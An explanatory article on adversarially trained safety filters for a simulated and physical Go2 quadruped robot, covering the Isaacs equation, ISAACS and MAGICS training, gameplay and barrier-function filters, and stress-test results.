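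In the 2024 work, the permitted starting states and the target set are the same set of low stances, so under the reach-avoid formula a robot has succeeded before anyone pushes it. The formula is useful inside the filter, which checks whether the robot could get back to safety after its next walking command, but it would be useless as a score for the whole run. This is a good reason to report the share of runs without a fall, as Nguyen and colleagues do.

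Starting in a low stance also makes the first moments easy. A test that began with the robot leaning or in mid-stride would be harder, and if some starts made a fall unavoidable, even a perfect controller would score below 100%. Nguyen and colleagues reused the same 1,000 starting states throughout, so no controller was tested on an easier set than another, although the set as a whole may be easy or hard.

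The choice of starting states can hide a difference between filters, as a pendulum experiment in the barrier-function paper shows. Oh and colleagues compared three filters. For each one, they started 20 runs near the edge of the region that the filter treated as safe, and pushed the pendulum with the worst disturbance they could calculate. All three filters had a safe rate of 100%, even though the learned filter's region was much larger and its runs therefore started from more difficult positions.

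### Why crouching works

The rigid-statue estimate for the Go2 also shows why a low stance does so well. Under a sideways push, the statue starts to tip when

force × height of the push > weight × half the stance width

The right-hand side is about 23 N·m however tall the statue is, so halving the height of the push doubles the force needed to tip it. That force is about 57 N at the full standing height of 40 cm and 114 N at 20 cm. If the robot also spreads its feet from 31 cm apart to 45 cm, the force needed rises to about 165 N, more than three times the test's limit.

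Friction gives the low robot another advantage. Suppose the feet grip until the sideways force reaches 60% of the weight, or 88 N. A steadily increasing push would tip the tall statue at 57 N, before its feet slip. The low one would start to slide at 88 N, well before it could tip, and the 2024 rule does not count sliding as a fall.

The calculation leaves out most of what makes the real problem difficult. It ignores any speed the torso already has, so it doesn't cover an adversary that rocks the robot back and forth. It also ignores upward pulls, which take weight off the feet. Unlike a statue, the real robot has legs that bend and motors that can give way, but it can also take a step. A crouching robot also has less height to lose. If its lowest torso corner is 12 cm above the ground, a sag of just over 2 cm counts as a failure.

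Even so, the difference is large. A robot that is already crouching can withstand a steady sideways push well above 50 N. If the robot is free to crouch, the difficult part of the test is probably getting down in time.

### Has a robot that only crouches passed?

Under the safety requirement in Nguyen and colleagues' paper, the robot must start in a permitted state and never enter the failure set, whatever permitted forces act on it. It does not have to move. This is reasonable for a fallback policy, whose job is to bring the robot to a safe stop. Nguyen and colleagues compare reaching the target set to a self-driving car pulling over.

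A safety filter should prevent falls without blocking safe commands. Nguyen and colleagues define a perfect filter as one that overrides every unsafe command and lets every safe one through. A filter that held the robot in a crouch might never allow a fall, but it would block many harmless steps. The safe rate measures only how well a filter prevents falls, so a filter that never lets the robot walk could score as well as an excellent one.

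The gap-jumping results show that this can happen in practice. With a filter trained only to avoid failure, the simulated robot was safe in 85.6% of runs but crossed the gap in just 0.8%. With a filter trained on strict reach-avoid-stay, its safety and success rates were both 86.9%. The two filters are almost equal if judged by safety alone. In the simulated car races from the same paper, both filters avoided collisions in about 98% of races, but the car with the avoid-only filter made one overtake per race, while the other made nearly ten.

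This is the main reason to add a task such as walking to a goal. Standing still then lowers the robot's task score, which the experimenter can measure in distance, time or completed crossings. The experimenter must also make new choices, such as how far the robot must go and how long it may take. If safety and task performance are combined into one score, a poor result may come from falling or from moving too slowly. Reporting the safe rate and the task score separately, as Oh and colleagues do for the gap jump, avoids that confusion.

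Competition is a less reliable remedy. In the touchdown game of Wu and colleagues, a robot that crouches on its starting line loses to any opponent that can walk the length of the field. But an opponent that falls loses immediately, so the crouching robot could win a fair number of games against opponents that fall often. Wu and colleagues also report how each policy does against the strongest opponent they tried, and a robot that never moves should do badly by that measure.

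## How is the worst-case force defined and found?

The worst force is the one that leaves the robot in the weakest position for the rest of the run, which may not be the one that tilts the torso furthest in the next hundredth of a second. A mild tug can do more harm if it makes the robot shift its weight onto a leg that the next tug can sweep away. Researchers therefore define the worst force through a two-player game, in which one equation determines the best move for each player. Nobody can solve that equation exactly for a quadruped, so researchers train neural networks to approximate the solution.

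### The Isaacs equation

The equation takes its name from Rufus Isaacs. In the form that Hsu and colleagues use for avoiding failure, it reads:

V(x) = min{ g(x), max over u of min over d of V(f(x, u, d)) }

| Symbol | Meaning | For the quadruped |
|---|---|---|
| x | Current state | 36 numbers |
| u | The robot's command | 12 changes in joint angle |
| d | The disturbance | A force of up to 50 N and the point where it acts |
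| f(x, u, d) | The state one step later | The output of the physics simulator |
| g(x) | Failure margin now | Negative if the robot has fallen |
| V(x) | Safety value | The lowest margin the robot will ever have if both sides play perfectly |

For each command, the inner "min over d" finds the force that leads to the lowest safety value one step later. "Max over u" then picks the command for which this lowest value is highest. The outer "min" takes the smaller of that value and the present margin. As before, the robot can stay safe if V(x) is zero or more, and the adversary can force a fall if it is negative.

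V appears on both sides, so the equation defines the value of each state in terms of the values of its neighbours. For a small problem, a computer can solve the equation by setting V to the present margin in every state, then applying the equation to every state repeatedly until the values stop changing. The first pass finds the states from which the adversary can force a fall within one step, the second finds those from which it needs two, and so on. The worst force in any state is then the d that produced the inner minimum.

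### One step with two commands and two forces

Suppose a robot is leaning slightly to its left. It can step left or crouch, and the adversary can push it left or right. The current failure margin is 0.04 m, and the invented numbers below are the safety values one step later.

| Command | Push left | Push right | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step left | 0.09 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| Crouch | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

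The robot should crouch, since 0.01 is the better of the two worst outcomes. The safety value of its current state, V(x), is the smaller of 0.04 and 0.01. This is 0.01, so the robot can stay safe.

The worst force depends on the command. In this example, a push to the right does most harm to a robot that steps left, and a push to the left does most harm to one that crouches. Training against random pushes can lead to the wrong choice. If each push is equally likely, stepping left averages 0.035 and crouching only 0.02, so a learner that maximises the average would step left. Half the time, this would put the robot in a state from which the adversary could force a fall.

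### Why does the adversary move second?

In the equation, the robot chooses a command first, and the adversary chooses a force after seeing that command. This order can determine whether a state counts as safe. If the value for crouching under a push to the left were −0.01 instead of 0.01, both commands would have a negative worst outcome, so the robot would be unsafe. With these same values, a robot that could see the push before choosing would step left against a push to the left (0.09) and crouch against a push to the right (0.03). Its worst outcome would be 0.03, so the same state would count as safe.

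A real robot can't foresee a push. It senses one only through the effect on its body, after it has already sent a command. Letting the adversary move second avoids giving the simulated robot information that a real one won't have. This makes the adversary slightly unrealistic, because neither a gust of wind nor a person with a rope can react to a motor command before the motors carry it out. But the adversary's advantage lasts only a hundredth of a second at a time, and a controller that is safe against this adversary is also safe against one that can't see its commands.

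Hsu and colleagues' definition of the safe set also requires a single control policy to keep the robot safe against every possible disturbance policy. Having one controller for steady pulls and another for rocking would not be enough, because the robot has no advance information about which it will face.

The networks that Hsu and colleagues trained in 2023, and those that Nguyen and colleagues trained in 2024, do not follow this order exactly. Their adversary receives the robot's state but not its command. This makes little difference against a fixed controller, because the adversary can learn over thousands of rounds which command to expect in each state. It matters more when the command comes from another source, such as a walking policy that the adversary did not train against.

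### The reach-avoid version

For the quadruped, Nguyen and colleagues add the target margin, written ℓ(x), which is zero or more when the robot is in a low, calm stance:

V(x) = min{ g(x), max{ ℓ(x), max over u of min over d of V(f(x, u, d)) } }

With the new "max", the robot gets credit for being in the target set now or for being able to get there later. In the altered example, the best outcome the robot could guarantee was −0.01. Suppose the four values there came from this version of the game. If the target margin is 0.02, the robot has already reached a stable stance, and V(x) is 0.02, the smaller of 0.04 and 0.02. The robot wins whatever the adversary could do next, because the method assumes that a simple controller can hold the stance from there. If the target margin is −0.03, the robot still has to reach the target, and it loses because V(x) is −0.01.

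Nguyen and colleagues also give a version with a deadline. At the last step, a state's value is the smaller of its two margins, and the equation gives the values for earlier steps, working backwards. A robot that is upright but still moving at the deadline therefore loses.

### Checking the answer on a pendulum

Oh and colleagues tested their learned safety values on a pendulum that balances upright. Its state has just two numbers, the angle θ from vertical and the speed of rotation, and it fails if it tilts more than 60° either way. The motor's command u can range from −20 to 20 and the disturbance F from −2 to 2. They act together as follows:

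angular acceleration = 10 sin θ + u/2 + (F/2) cos θ

The first term is gravity, which has a stronger effect the further the pendulum leans. The worst disturbance is easy to work out here because F is multiplied by cos θ, which is positive everywhere within 60° of vertical. Whenever the pendulum is falling to the right, the adversary does the most harm by pushing right at full strength.

The best defence is for the motor to push back at full strength, which leaves a net braking effect of 10 − 10 sin θ − cos θ. This falls from 9 when the pendulum is vertical to 0.84 at the 60° limit, so the motor can always overcome gravity and the adversary together, though barely at 60°. Adding up the braking between 0° and 60° gives the fastest rotation from which a vertical pendulum can still be saved, about 174° per second.

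Safety rules written by hand can fall far short of this. Oh and colleagues compared their learned values with two formulas. The first, which they included only as a rough reference, came from earlier work that put no limit on the motor. It allows a vertical pendulum to move at up to 29° per second. They derived the second themselves to be valid under the motor limit, and it allows 56° per second. This second formula is cautious because it assumes the weak braking available at 60° throughout, although braking is much stronger for most of the way.

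Oh and colleagues solved the Isaacs equation on a grid to get the pendulum's full set of safe states, then plotted the learned set over it. The learned set nearly fills the true one and is much larger than the sets that either formula allows. They do not give a percentage for the overlap. However, the pendulum is an easy case because the adversary chooses only one number, and the most harmful choice is always an extreme value in an obvious direction. A quadruped's feet stick, slip and leave the ground, so the most harmful force can change abruptly.

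### Why a grid cannot work for the quadruped

For their five-variable race car, Hsu and colleagues used a grid of about 91 million values, which took 0.7 gigabytes of storage. At the same spacing, a grid for seven variables would take about a terabyte, and the quadruped has 36 variables.

Besides storing the grid, the computer must search for the best command and the worst force at every grid point. Even if it tried only the highest and lowest values of each of the 12 command numbers and 6 force numbers, it would have to simulate 262,144 combinations per point and repeat this on every pass.

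A neural network avoids this by computing each state's value with a formula instead of storing a separate value for every state. The formula has many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training adjusts to fit the states that come up in simulated games. For the car, the learned value function needed less than a thousandth as many numbers as the grid. However, a network may be badly wrong about states that the games rarely reach, whereas the grid method treats every region of the state space the same way.

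### How ISAACS trains the two sides

ISAACS trains three neural networks together. The controller chooses the robot's commands, the adversary chooses the forces, and the critic estimates the safety value that results from a given state, command and force. The method builds on soft actor-critic, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm that gives policies a small bonus for varying their actions, to keep them exploring. Hsu and colleagues gradually reduce this bonus during training.

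They do not start the contest from scratch. First they train a controller with no disturbance at all, then they freeze it and train an adversary to attack it. After that, the two sides learn together:

1. The program picks a starting state and an adversary from a leaderboard of past versions, favouring those that have won most often.
2. The current controller plays a game against that adversary in the simulator.
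3. At each time step, the program stores the state, the command, the force, the next state and its margin in a replay buffer, which is a large memory of past experience.
4. The program draws a random batch from the buffer and adjusts the critic so that its estimates come closer to the Isaacs equation.
5. It adjusts the adversary so that its forces lower the critic's estimates.
6. Less often, it adjusts the controller so that its commands raise them.
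7. From time to time, it plays the current controller and adversary against the past versions on the leaderboard, ranks each side by its win rate against all its opponents, and drops the worst if the list is full.

The replay buffer saves a lot of simulation. Each stored step records how the robot moved under a particular command and force. That record stays accurate however much the policies change, so the program can learn from the same stumble many times.

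In step 4, the critic needs something to aim at, and nobody knows the true safety values. The program builds a target from the margin in the next state and the critic's own estimate of what follows. For the reach-avoid game of Nguyen and colleagues, the formula is:

target = γ × min{ g′, max{ ℓ′, Q′ } } + (1 − γ) × min{ ℓ′, g′ }

Here g′ and ℓ′ are the two margins in the next state, Q′ is the critic's estimate from that state onward, and γ is the discount factor. Wang and colleagues explain a similar discount as a small chance, 1 − γ, that the game ends immediately. Suppose γ is 0.99, the next failure margin is 0.07, the next target margin is −0.02 and the critic's estimate is 0.03. The first part gives 0.99 × 0.03 = 0.0297 and the second gives 0.01 × −0.02 = −0.0002, so the critic's training target is 0.0295. If the critic had predicted 0.05 for this step, the program would adjust the critic's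 weights to lower the prediction.

The target contains the critic's own estimate, so early targets are mostly wrong. They improve because the margins come from the simulator. Once the critic is accurate for states close to a fall, it can give better targets for the states that lead to them.

Steps 5 and 6 run at different speeds because the controller and the adversary keep adapting to each other. If the adversary finds that pushes to the left work well, the controller learns to brace against them. The adversary then switches to pushing right, and the controller adapts again and forgets how to handle pushes to the left. This cycle can repeat without either side becoming much better. Updating the controller less often gives the adversary time to find a strong attack on a nearly fixed opponent. It also comes closer to the order of moves in the Isaacs equation, in which the adversary responds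 to the robot's choice. The leaderboard directly addresses forgetting, since a controller that has lost its defence against an old attack will soon face that attack again. Nguyen and colleagues describe both measures as options when they apply the method to the quadruped.

Both policies learn only from the critic's estimates. If the critic wrongly rates a certain lean as harmless, training won't teach the adversary to push the robot into it or the controller to avoid it. Exploration and further games may correct the mistake, but only if the robot enters that lean often enough.

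### Why margins taught faster than rewards

When Nguyen and colleagues replaced the margins with the simple signal of +1, −1 and 0, training took longer, even though that version also had a learning adversary. They attributed this to how much information each step carries. A robot that is walking or stumbling is in neither set, so nearly every step of a game scores 0. If a push drops one corner of the torso from 20 cm to 13 cm and the robot recovers, the simple signal stays at 0. The failure margin falls from 0.10 to 0.03, so the adversary can learn that the push was promising and the controller can learn that its response was poor. With the simple signal, both have to wait for a fall and then work out, over many updates, which earlier steps caused it.

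The two versions also have different goals. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up rewards over time, so a robot that holds a stable stance for 100 steps and then falls can score almost 100, while one that keeps stepping about and never falls scores 0. The reach-avoid formula takes the worst margin along the way, so time spent in a good stance earns nothing extra. The experiment changed the amount of information and the goal together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. Each controller also faced the adversary it had trained with, so the curves don't compare the controllers against a common opponent.

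### What MAGICS adds

The ISAACS training procedure has no proof of convergence. In MAGICS, Wang and colleagues made two changes to the procedure so that they could prove a convergence result.

Wang and colleagues let the adversary learn faster than the controller by adjusting it in larger steps, whereas ISAACS adjusts it more often. They also changed how the critic learns. An ordinary critic updates as if the two policies were fixed, but both will change in response to its new estimates. The MAGICS critic accounts for this by calculating how a small change in its own weights would alter the controller and the adversary, and how those changes would in turn affect its own error. Wang and colleagues treat this as a three-player game in which the critic moves first, the controller second and the adversary last.

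With this calculation, a full update in the version based on soft actor-critic takes about 10.5 times as much computation as an ordinary one. Wang and colleagues use an approximation that reduces this to about 1.8 times, so the procedure they ran is not exactly the one in the proof.

The theorem concerns a local equilibrium, a combination of networks in which no small change to the adversary makes it more harmful and no small change to the controller helps once the adversary has responded. Training converges to such a point with probability one if it starts close enough, the adversary learns faster than the controller by a large enough factor, and the critic learns more slowly than both. The proof also assumes smooth functions and step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate. According to a companion result, if the adversary is fast enough, other points where the policies could stop changing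 are unstable, so a small random change should move training away from them.

The equilibrium is only local, which limits what it means for safety. An adversary can satisfy the definition with a sideways pull that no small adjustment would improve, even if a completely different attack, such as lifting the front of the torso in mid-stride, would do more harm. The theorem also doesn't show that training will start near an equilibrium, or that the resulting controller will keep the robot upright.

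Wang and colleagues tested both changes in a tournament on a simulated pendulum, which the controller had to swing up and hold upright. They trained some controllers and adversaries with both changes, some with only the faster adversary, and some with neither. The table shows the share of games each controller won in the version based on soft actor-critic, the algorithm used for the quadruped.

| Controller trained with | Against the adversary from full MAGICS | Against the faster adversary only | Against the adversary with neither change |
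|---|---|---|---|
| Full MAGICS | 66.5% | 63.25% | 80.75% |
| Faster adversary only | 51.5% | 57.5% | 83.0% |
| Neither change | 61.25% | 60.25% | 80.25% |

The columns show how strong the adversaries were. On average, controllers won about 81% of games against the adversary with neither change, but only about 60% against either of the others. Faster learning therefore accounts for nearly all of the adversary's improvement. Wang and colleagues suggest that the new critic also encourages the adversary to find different attacks, but these figures barely support that.

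The critic seems to help the controller more. The full MAGICS controller won 70% of its games on average, compared with 64% for the one trained with only a faster adversary and 67% for the one with neither change. The controller trained with only a faster adversary did slightly better against the weakest opponent, however. In a second version, based on a different learning algorithm, the full MAGICS controller did better than the other two against all three adversaries. A stronger training opponent is evidently not enough by itself, because speeding up the adversary without changing the critic made the controller in this version much worse, with win rates of 36% to 41%, compared with 53% to 60% with neither change.

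### Training an adversary against many controllers

The barrier-function filter of Oh and colleagues needs a different kind of adversary. To find the smallest safe change to the walking policy's command, the filter evaluates many possible commands and estimates how much harm the worst force could do after each. An adversary trained against one controller has learned which forces do the most harm after that controller's commands. After an unfamiliar command, it may choose a less harmful force, and the filter would then underestimate the danger.

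Oh and colleagues therefore add another round of training. They collect saved copies of controllers from different stages of several training runs with different random starting points. These controllers range from clumsy to skilled, so they produce a wide range of states and commands. The adversary then trains on this mixture to find the force that lowers the critic's estimate most. It receives the robot's command as well as its state, which matches the order of moves in the Isaacs equation more closely than the 2024 adversary did.

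The trained adversary replaces a slow search over all permitted forces, which the filter would otherwise have to repeat for each command it considered at every time step. Instead, the network outputs one force and the critic computes one estimate.

The mathematical guarantee is again local. If the trained adversary is at least as harmful as any network with nearly the same weights, then a command that passes the check against it would also pass against those networks. The guarantee doesn't cover an adversary that attacks differently. It also relies on the critic's estimate of harm, so any errors in the critic carry over. In their quadruped experiment, Oh and colleagues used the same adversary inside the filter and to test it, so the filter and the test could both have missed an attack that this adversary hadn't found.

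### How close does training get to the worst case?

The five-variable car provides the most direct measurement because Hsu and colleagues had the exact solution from the grid, so they could compare their learned networks with a perfect controller and a perfect adversary. The car drove along a straight road with five obstacles while the disturbance altered the rate of change of each state variable. They ran the comparison from all 91 million grid points.

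The critic's mistakes were mostly on the cautious side. Its false-safe rate (dangerous states rated as safe) was 1.4%, and its false-unsafe rate (safe states rated as dangerous) was 20.4%. Against the perfect adversary, the learned controller failed from 10.4% of the states in which a perfect controller would have stayed safe.

The learned adversary missed some of these failures. Hsu and colleagues replayed the games from states where the perfect adversary could defeat the learned controller, this time using the learned adversary. The car stayed safe in 12% of cases.

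The miss rate of the quadruped's adversary could well be higher than that of the car's. It has six numbers to choose instead of five, and the state is seven times as large. The quadruped is also harder to model than the fairly simple car, because its feet keep making and breaking contact with the ground. Nobody can measure the miss rate without an exact solution, but Nguyen and colleagues expect their learned adversary to fall short of the true worst case in at least some regions of the state space.

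Their quadruped results support this. Their learned policy had a safe rate of 37% under the adversary they trained specifically to attack it, but only 17% under the one they trained against the gameplay filter. The first adversary's training had therefore missed much more effective attacks within the same 50 N limit.

In practice, "worst-case" means the worst sequence of forces found in a particular training run. The robot's true worst-case safe rate is therefore at most the measured rate, apart from chance variation between test runs.

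## How does a stabilising policy protect a robot that is walking?

The fallback policy can bring a robot into a stable crouch but cannot make it walk. To protect a walking robot, researchers combine the fallback policy with a task policy and a safety filter. Most published scores for this test are for the whole combination, so readers need to know which programs were running.

In their simulated stress test, Nguyen and colleagues scored four controllers: the learned fallback policy alone, the walking policy alone, and the walking policy with each of two filters. A robot can fall under a filter either because the filter let through a command it should have blocked, or because the filter switched to the fallback policy in time but the fallback failed to keep the robot upright. The score for the fallback alone only partly helps to distinguish these causes, because it covers only the learned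 network, whereas the fallback inside the filter switches to a simple stance controller once the robot reaches the target set.

A filter can also supply skill that the task policy lacks. In the gap-jumping experiment of Oh and colleagues, the task policy only walks towards the far side. The filter changes its commands so that the robot builds up speed, crouches and jumps. A high success rate in this experiment therefore reflects the filter's skill more than the walking policy's.

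The three filter designs below differ in how they check a command and in what they do when a command fails the check. Suppose a robot is walking forwards with its left front leg in the air when someone pulls its torso to the left with a force of 40 N. The walking policy's command is to swing the leg forwards as usual. The filters receive only the robot's state, in which the torso has begun to roll to the left, and have no measurement of the pull itself. The safety values and timings in this example are invented.

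### Switching on a learned value

The simplest design reuses the critic, the network that learned during training to estimate safety values. The filter gives the critic the current state and the proposed command, then compares the estimate with a threshold. If the estimate is high enough, the command goes to the motors. Otherwise the fallback policy takes over.

With exact safety values, the threshold could be zero, and the filter would override only those commands that let the adversary force a fall. A learned critic makes mistakes, so Nguyen and colleagues tried a range of thresholds and chose one for all their experiments. The check takes little computation. Their critic has three hidden layers of 128 units, so one estimate needs roughly 40,000 multiplications.

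Suppose the threshold is 0.02. At first the critic rates the leg swing at 0.04, so the robot keeps walking. As the torso rolls, the rating drops to 0.03 and then to 0.015. Because the rating is now below the threshold, the fallback policy takes over, plants the leg further out to the left and lowers the torso.

This protection works only if the critic's estimates are accurate. If the true value is −0.01 when the critic estimates 0.03, the robot walks on past the point where the fallback policy could have saved it. A higher threshold tolerates larger errors of this kind but blocks more harmless steps. Nguyen and colleagues found that their critic was often unreliable, too cautious, or both.

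Errors in the estimated value matter more because the switching filter leaves the walking policy in charge for as long as possible, so the fallback takes over when little margin remains. An error of 0.01 does no harm when the true value is 0.05, but near the threshold it can determine whether the fallback takes over in time. In their barrier-function paper, Oh and colleagues give this as the reason a switching filter protected their simulated Go2 poorly.

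### Simulating one match

The gameplay filter replaces the critic's estimate with a simulation. It copies the robot's current state into the physics simulator and plays one short match:

1. The simulated robot carries out the walking policy's proposed command for one step.
2. The fallback policy controls it from then on. The learned adversary pushes throughout.
3. The robot wins if it reaches the target set without falling. It loses if it falls first, or if 300 steps (3 seconds) pass before it gets there.
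4. After a win, the real robot carries out the walking command. After a loss, the fallback policy takes over.

The match tests whether the robot could still save itself if the filter waited one more step before intervening.

In the example, the robot wins the simulated match that starts just before the pull. The adversary shoves it, and the fallback policy brings it into a crouch within 0.8 seconds. By the next match, the real robot's torso is rolling left. In the simulation, the robot swings its leg, the adversary pushes left, and a corner of the torso drops below 10 cm after 0.6 seconds. The filter therefore switches the real robot to the fallback policy before its torso can drop that low.

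The filter had no warning of the pull, but it had allowed the earlier steps only because the robot could have recovered from the adversary's push at the time. If that push was at least as harmful as the real pull, the robot still had time to recover when the pull began.

A match takes time to compute, so on a physical robot the filter decides once every ten steps. A match that starts from the state at step 0 finishes by step 10, and its result applies from step 10 to step 19. To allow for this delay, the simulated robot follows the walking policy for ten steps instead of one. If the pull begins just after step 0, the first match to include its effects starts at step 10, and the fallback policy cannot take over before step 20.

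### What a simulated win or loss proves

Nguyen and colleagues stress that a match is more informative when the simulated robot falls than when it stays upright. Because every push is within the 50 N limit, a fall proves that a permitted sequence of pushes can topple it when the filter waits, however poor the adversary is. The filter also records the predicted fall. Unlike a critic's estimate of 0.015, this record lets an engineer look at the fall afterwards and decide whether the robot really needs to guard against that situation.

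The proof applies only to matches that end in a fall. If the simulated robot is still stepping when time runs out, the filter intervenes without proof that the robot would fall. The proof is also limited to the simulator's version of the robot and this particular fallback policy. A better policy might have survived the same pushes. A loss also doesn't show that the real robot will be safe if the fallback takes over now, because the match didn't simulate that.

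A win proves much less, because the fallback policy has survived only one sequence of pushes, chosen by an adversary that may have missed a more harmful one. The filter could then approve a walking command just before a real pull of 45 N topples the robot. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this danger.

They still prefer the match to the critic because errors can come from fewer places. The fallback policy in the match is the same program that would control the real robot, and the simulator calculates the motion step by step, so the adversary is the only doubtful part within the simulated world. An error in the critic can make a safe command look dangerous or a dangerous one look safe, so neither verdict is a proof.

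### Changing the command as little as possible

The filter in the barrier-function paper, called a robust Q-CBF, adjusts an unsafe command instead of replacing it. (CBF stands for control barrier function, and Q is the usual symbol in reinforcement learning for a function that rates an action in a given state.) At every step, it looks for the command closest to the walking policy's that satisfies

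lowest safety value any permitted force can cause after the command ≥ β(V(x))

V(x) is the present safety value, and β is a function that sets how much of it the robot must keep at each step. If β requires 90%, a robot with a value of 0.05 must keep at least 0.045 after one step and 0.0405 after two. After ten steps it still has at least 0.017. The robot can lose its safety margin, but more and more slowly as it approaches the edge of safety. A switching filter would let it lose most of that margin in a single step.

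If the values are exact, the filter can always find a permitted command. The fallback policy's command preserves all of V(x) even under the worst force, so it satisfies any rule that requires preserving V(x) or less. The next state is then also safe, so the same argument applies there. Oh and colleagues prove this for every state from which the robot can stay safe.

In the example, the robot's safety value is 0.05 when the pull begins, and the planned leg swing would lower it to 0.04. The switching filter allows this swing, but the Q-CBF requires a value of at least 0.045. It adjusts the command slightly, swinging the leg a little further to the left and bending the other knees a little, so the robot keeps walking with a lower, wider gait. If the pull continues, the corrections grow. The Q-CBF therefore intervenes earlier than the switching filter, but more gently.

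The filter checks each candidate command against the worst force that could follow it. The learned adversary supplies that force without a search. Wu and colleagues also limit the search over commands. Their version takes a fixed number of small steps towards a command that meets the condition, and uses the fallback policy if it finds none.

The design uses the critic to estimate both the present safety value and the value after each candidate command. Searching may also make the critic's errors more harmful. If the critic gives a safe value to an unsafe foot placement, and that placement is close to the one the walking policy commanded, the search is likely to select it. Oh and colleagues note that their guarantees do not automatically apply to learned values. They suggest checking a learned filter with statistical tests or with simulated matches like those of the gameplay filter, so engineers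 could combine the designs.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) describes a similar filter from a separate group at the Technical University of Darmstadt. Its critic estimates the chance that a simulated Go2 will get through the next half-second without failing. The filter approximates the critic's score as a straight-line function of the command near the proposed one, so it can calculate the correction with a single formula instead of a search. For example, if the score is 0.015 too low and rises by 0.2 for each unit of extra hip movement, the filter adds 0.075 units. The approximation gets worse as the correction grows.

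Ju and colleagues train several critics and give most weight to the pessimistic ones, to guard against overconfidence. They also make the correction smaller when the critics disagree, but this means the filter acts less forcefully in the states where its information is least reliable. Critics that predicted a full second ahead were harder to train, tended to be too cautious, and generally did worse than those that predicted half a second. The robot in these tests faced random disturbances instead of a learned adversary, so the results provide little evidence about worst-case pushes.

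### Why a filtered robot may stutter

Suppose the pull in the example lasts several seconds and the robot has the switching filter. The fallback policy lowers the torso, which raises the safety value above the threshold. The walking policy then regains control and lifts the leg again, so the value falls and the fallback policy takes over again. Engineers call this rapid alternation chattering. In the barrier-function experiment, it often kept the simulated Go2 from making meaningful progress. The gameplay filter can also alternate, but it can switch only when it makes a new decision.

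Chattering arises partly because the walking policy has no information about the filter. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a policy can propose the same unsafe action repeatedly. The paper proposes keeping the filter on while the task policy trains, so that the policy learns from what happens after each override. It also proves that a perfect filter does not reduce long-run performance. Such a filter passes every safe command unchanged, so the best safe policy behaves the same with or without it, and a learner that trains with the filter can do equally well. Nobody has a perfect filter for a quadruped, so some loss of performance is likely in practice.

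Wu and colleagues tested the remedy in a version of their touchdown game with one attacker and one defender. They added a filter to four policies that had trained without one. The filter reduced the best policy's win rate from 68.1% to 46.0% of simulated games and barely changed its safe rate (69.7% before and 69.1% after). The other three became safer, but two of them also won less often. A policy that had trained with the filter won 77.5% of its games and had a safe rate of 87.9%. The handwritten walking policy in the 2024 experiments was not trained, so it could not adapt to its filter in this way.

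### How fast can the filters run?

In the physical experiments of Nguyen and colleagues, the gameplay filter ran on a separate computer. About 3.5 times a second, the robot sent its state over a wireless link, and the computer simulated a match and sent back a yes or no. If each check began as soon as the last one ended, it took about 0.29 seconds. The wireless round trip took up about 70% of that time, leaving less than 0.09 seconds for the simulation. The computer was therefore simulating up to three seconds of motion at about 35 times real speed, on one core of a 3 GHz laptop processor.

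The published timings do not quite match. At a hundredth of a second per step, ten steps last 0.1 seconds, but 3.5 checks a second are about 0.29 seconds apart. They would match if the physical robot's control loop ran at about 35 steps a second, but the paper does not say whether it did.

The experiments did not use the Go2's second on-board computer, which has six cores that run at half the speed of the laptop's. Running the simulation there would remove the wireless link. If the simulation took twice as long, each check would take about 0.17 seconds, allowing about six a second. Nguyen and colleagues likewise estimate that the delay would be similar or possibly shorter on board.

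A Q-CBF simulates nothing while the robot runs, so it can work much faster. Wu and colleagues ran their walking policy and filter together on a Jetson Nano, a small computer suitable for mobile robots, at 50 steps a second, about 14 times the gameplay filter's rate.

An object dropped from the Go2's standing height of 40 cm hits the ground in 0.29 seconds, about the time the gameplay filter needed for one check. A robot usually topples more slowly, but a pull that begins just after a check has started could act for nearly 0.6 seconds before the fallback policy takes over. Because the filter cannot depend on reacting quickly, it has to keep the robot out of states in which a pull would be dangerous. This makes the strength of its simulated adversary especially important.

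## What have the simulated tests found?

The choice of adversary affects the simulated scores more than almost anything else. In the 2024 experiments, the same walking robot with the same filter survived 89% of runs under one set of forces and 3% under another, both limited to 50 N. The highest score so far is 50 safe runs out of 50, in a 2026 experiment where the filter could predict the adversary's forces.

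### A new adversary for every controller

In their "bespoke ultimate stress test", Nguyen and colleagues froze four finished controllers and trained a new adversary against each one to make it fall. The controllers were the learned fallback policy alone, the walking policy alone, and the walking policy with either the gameplay filter or the switching filter that relies on the critic.

Freezing the controller turns the adversary's training into an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with a single learner. This requires the controller's response to depend only on the robot's present state. The gameplay filter meets this condition even though it simulates up to three seconds ahead, because a given state always leads to the same simulated match and decision. But the training takes a lot of computation, because each practice step can include a match of up to 300 steps. A million practice steps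 could therefore take 300 million simulation steps.

They then ran every adversary against every controller 1,000 times, and added two kinds of random force, one drawn from anywhere in the permitted set and one drawn only from its extreme points, such as 50 N straight ahead with no sideways or vertical part. The table shows the safe rates, with bold type where a controller faced the adversary trained against it.

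| Controller | Adversary for the fallback policy | Adversary for the walking policy | Adversary for the gameplay filter | Adversary for the switching filter | Random forces | Random extreme forces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback policy alone | **37%** | 38% | 17% | 44% | 88% | 85% |
| Walking policy alone | 0% | **0%** | 0% | 0% | 3% | 3% |
| Walking policy with gameplay filter | 42% | 35% | **3%** | 45% | 84% | 89% |
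| Walking policy with switching filter | 37% | 34% | 10% | **44%** | 86% | 86% |

Each figure comes from 1,000 runs, so chance can account for differences of up to about three percentage points either way. The gap between 3% and 10% is therefore real, but a gap such as 35% against 34% could be due to chance.

Without a filter, the walking policy almost always falls, even under random forces. With either filter, it survives about six runs in seven under random forces and between 34% and 45% of runs against three of the four adversaries. Against the fourth, which was trained to defeat the gameplay filter, it survives only 3% of runs with one filter and 10% with the other.

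Random extreme forces were no harder to withstand than ordinary random ones, and the gameplay filter did slightly better against the extreme ones. Making random pushes as strong as the rules allow evidently does not make them much more dangerous, so the learned adversaries' effect must come mostly from the direction and timing of their pushes.

### What is left of the claim to robustness?

By the lift standard that Nguyen and colleagues defend, a robot designed for 50 N must withstand every permitted sequence of forces. None of the four controllers meets this standard. With the gameplay filter, the simulated robot fell in about 970 of 1,000 runs against the filter's own adversary, and each fall shows that some permitted sequence topples the robot from that starting state. Later experiments with a weaker adversary cannot overturn this result.

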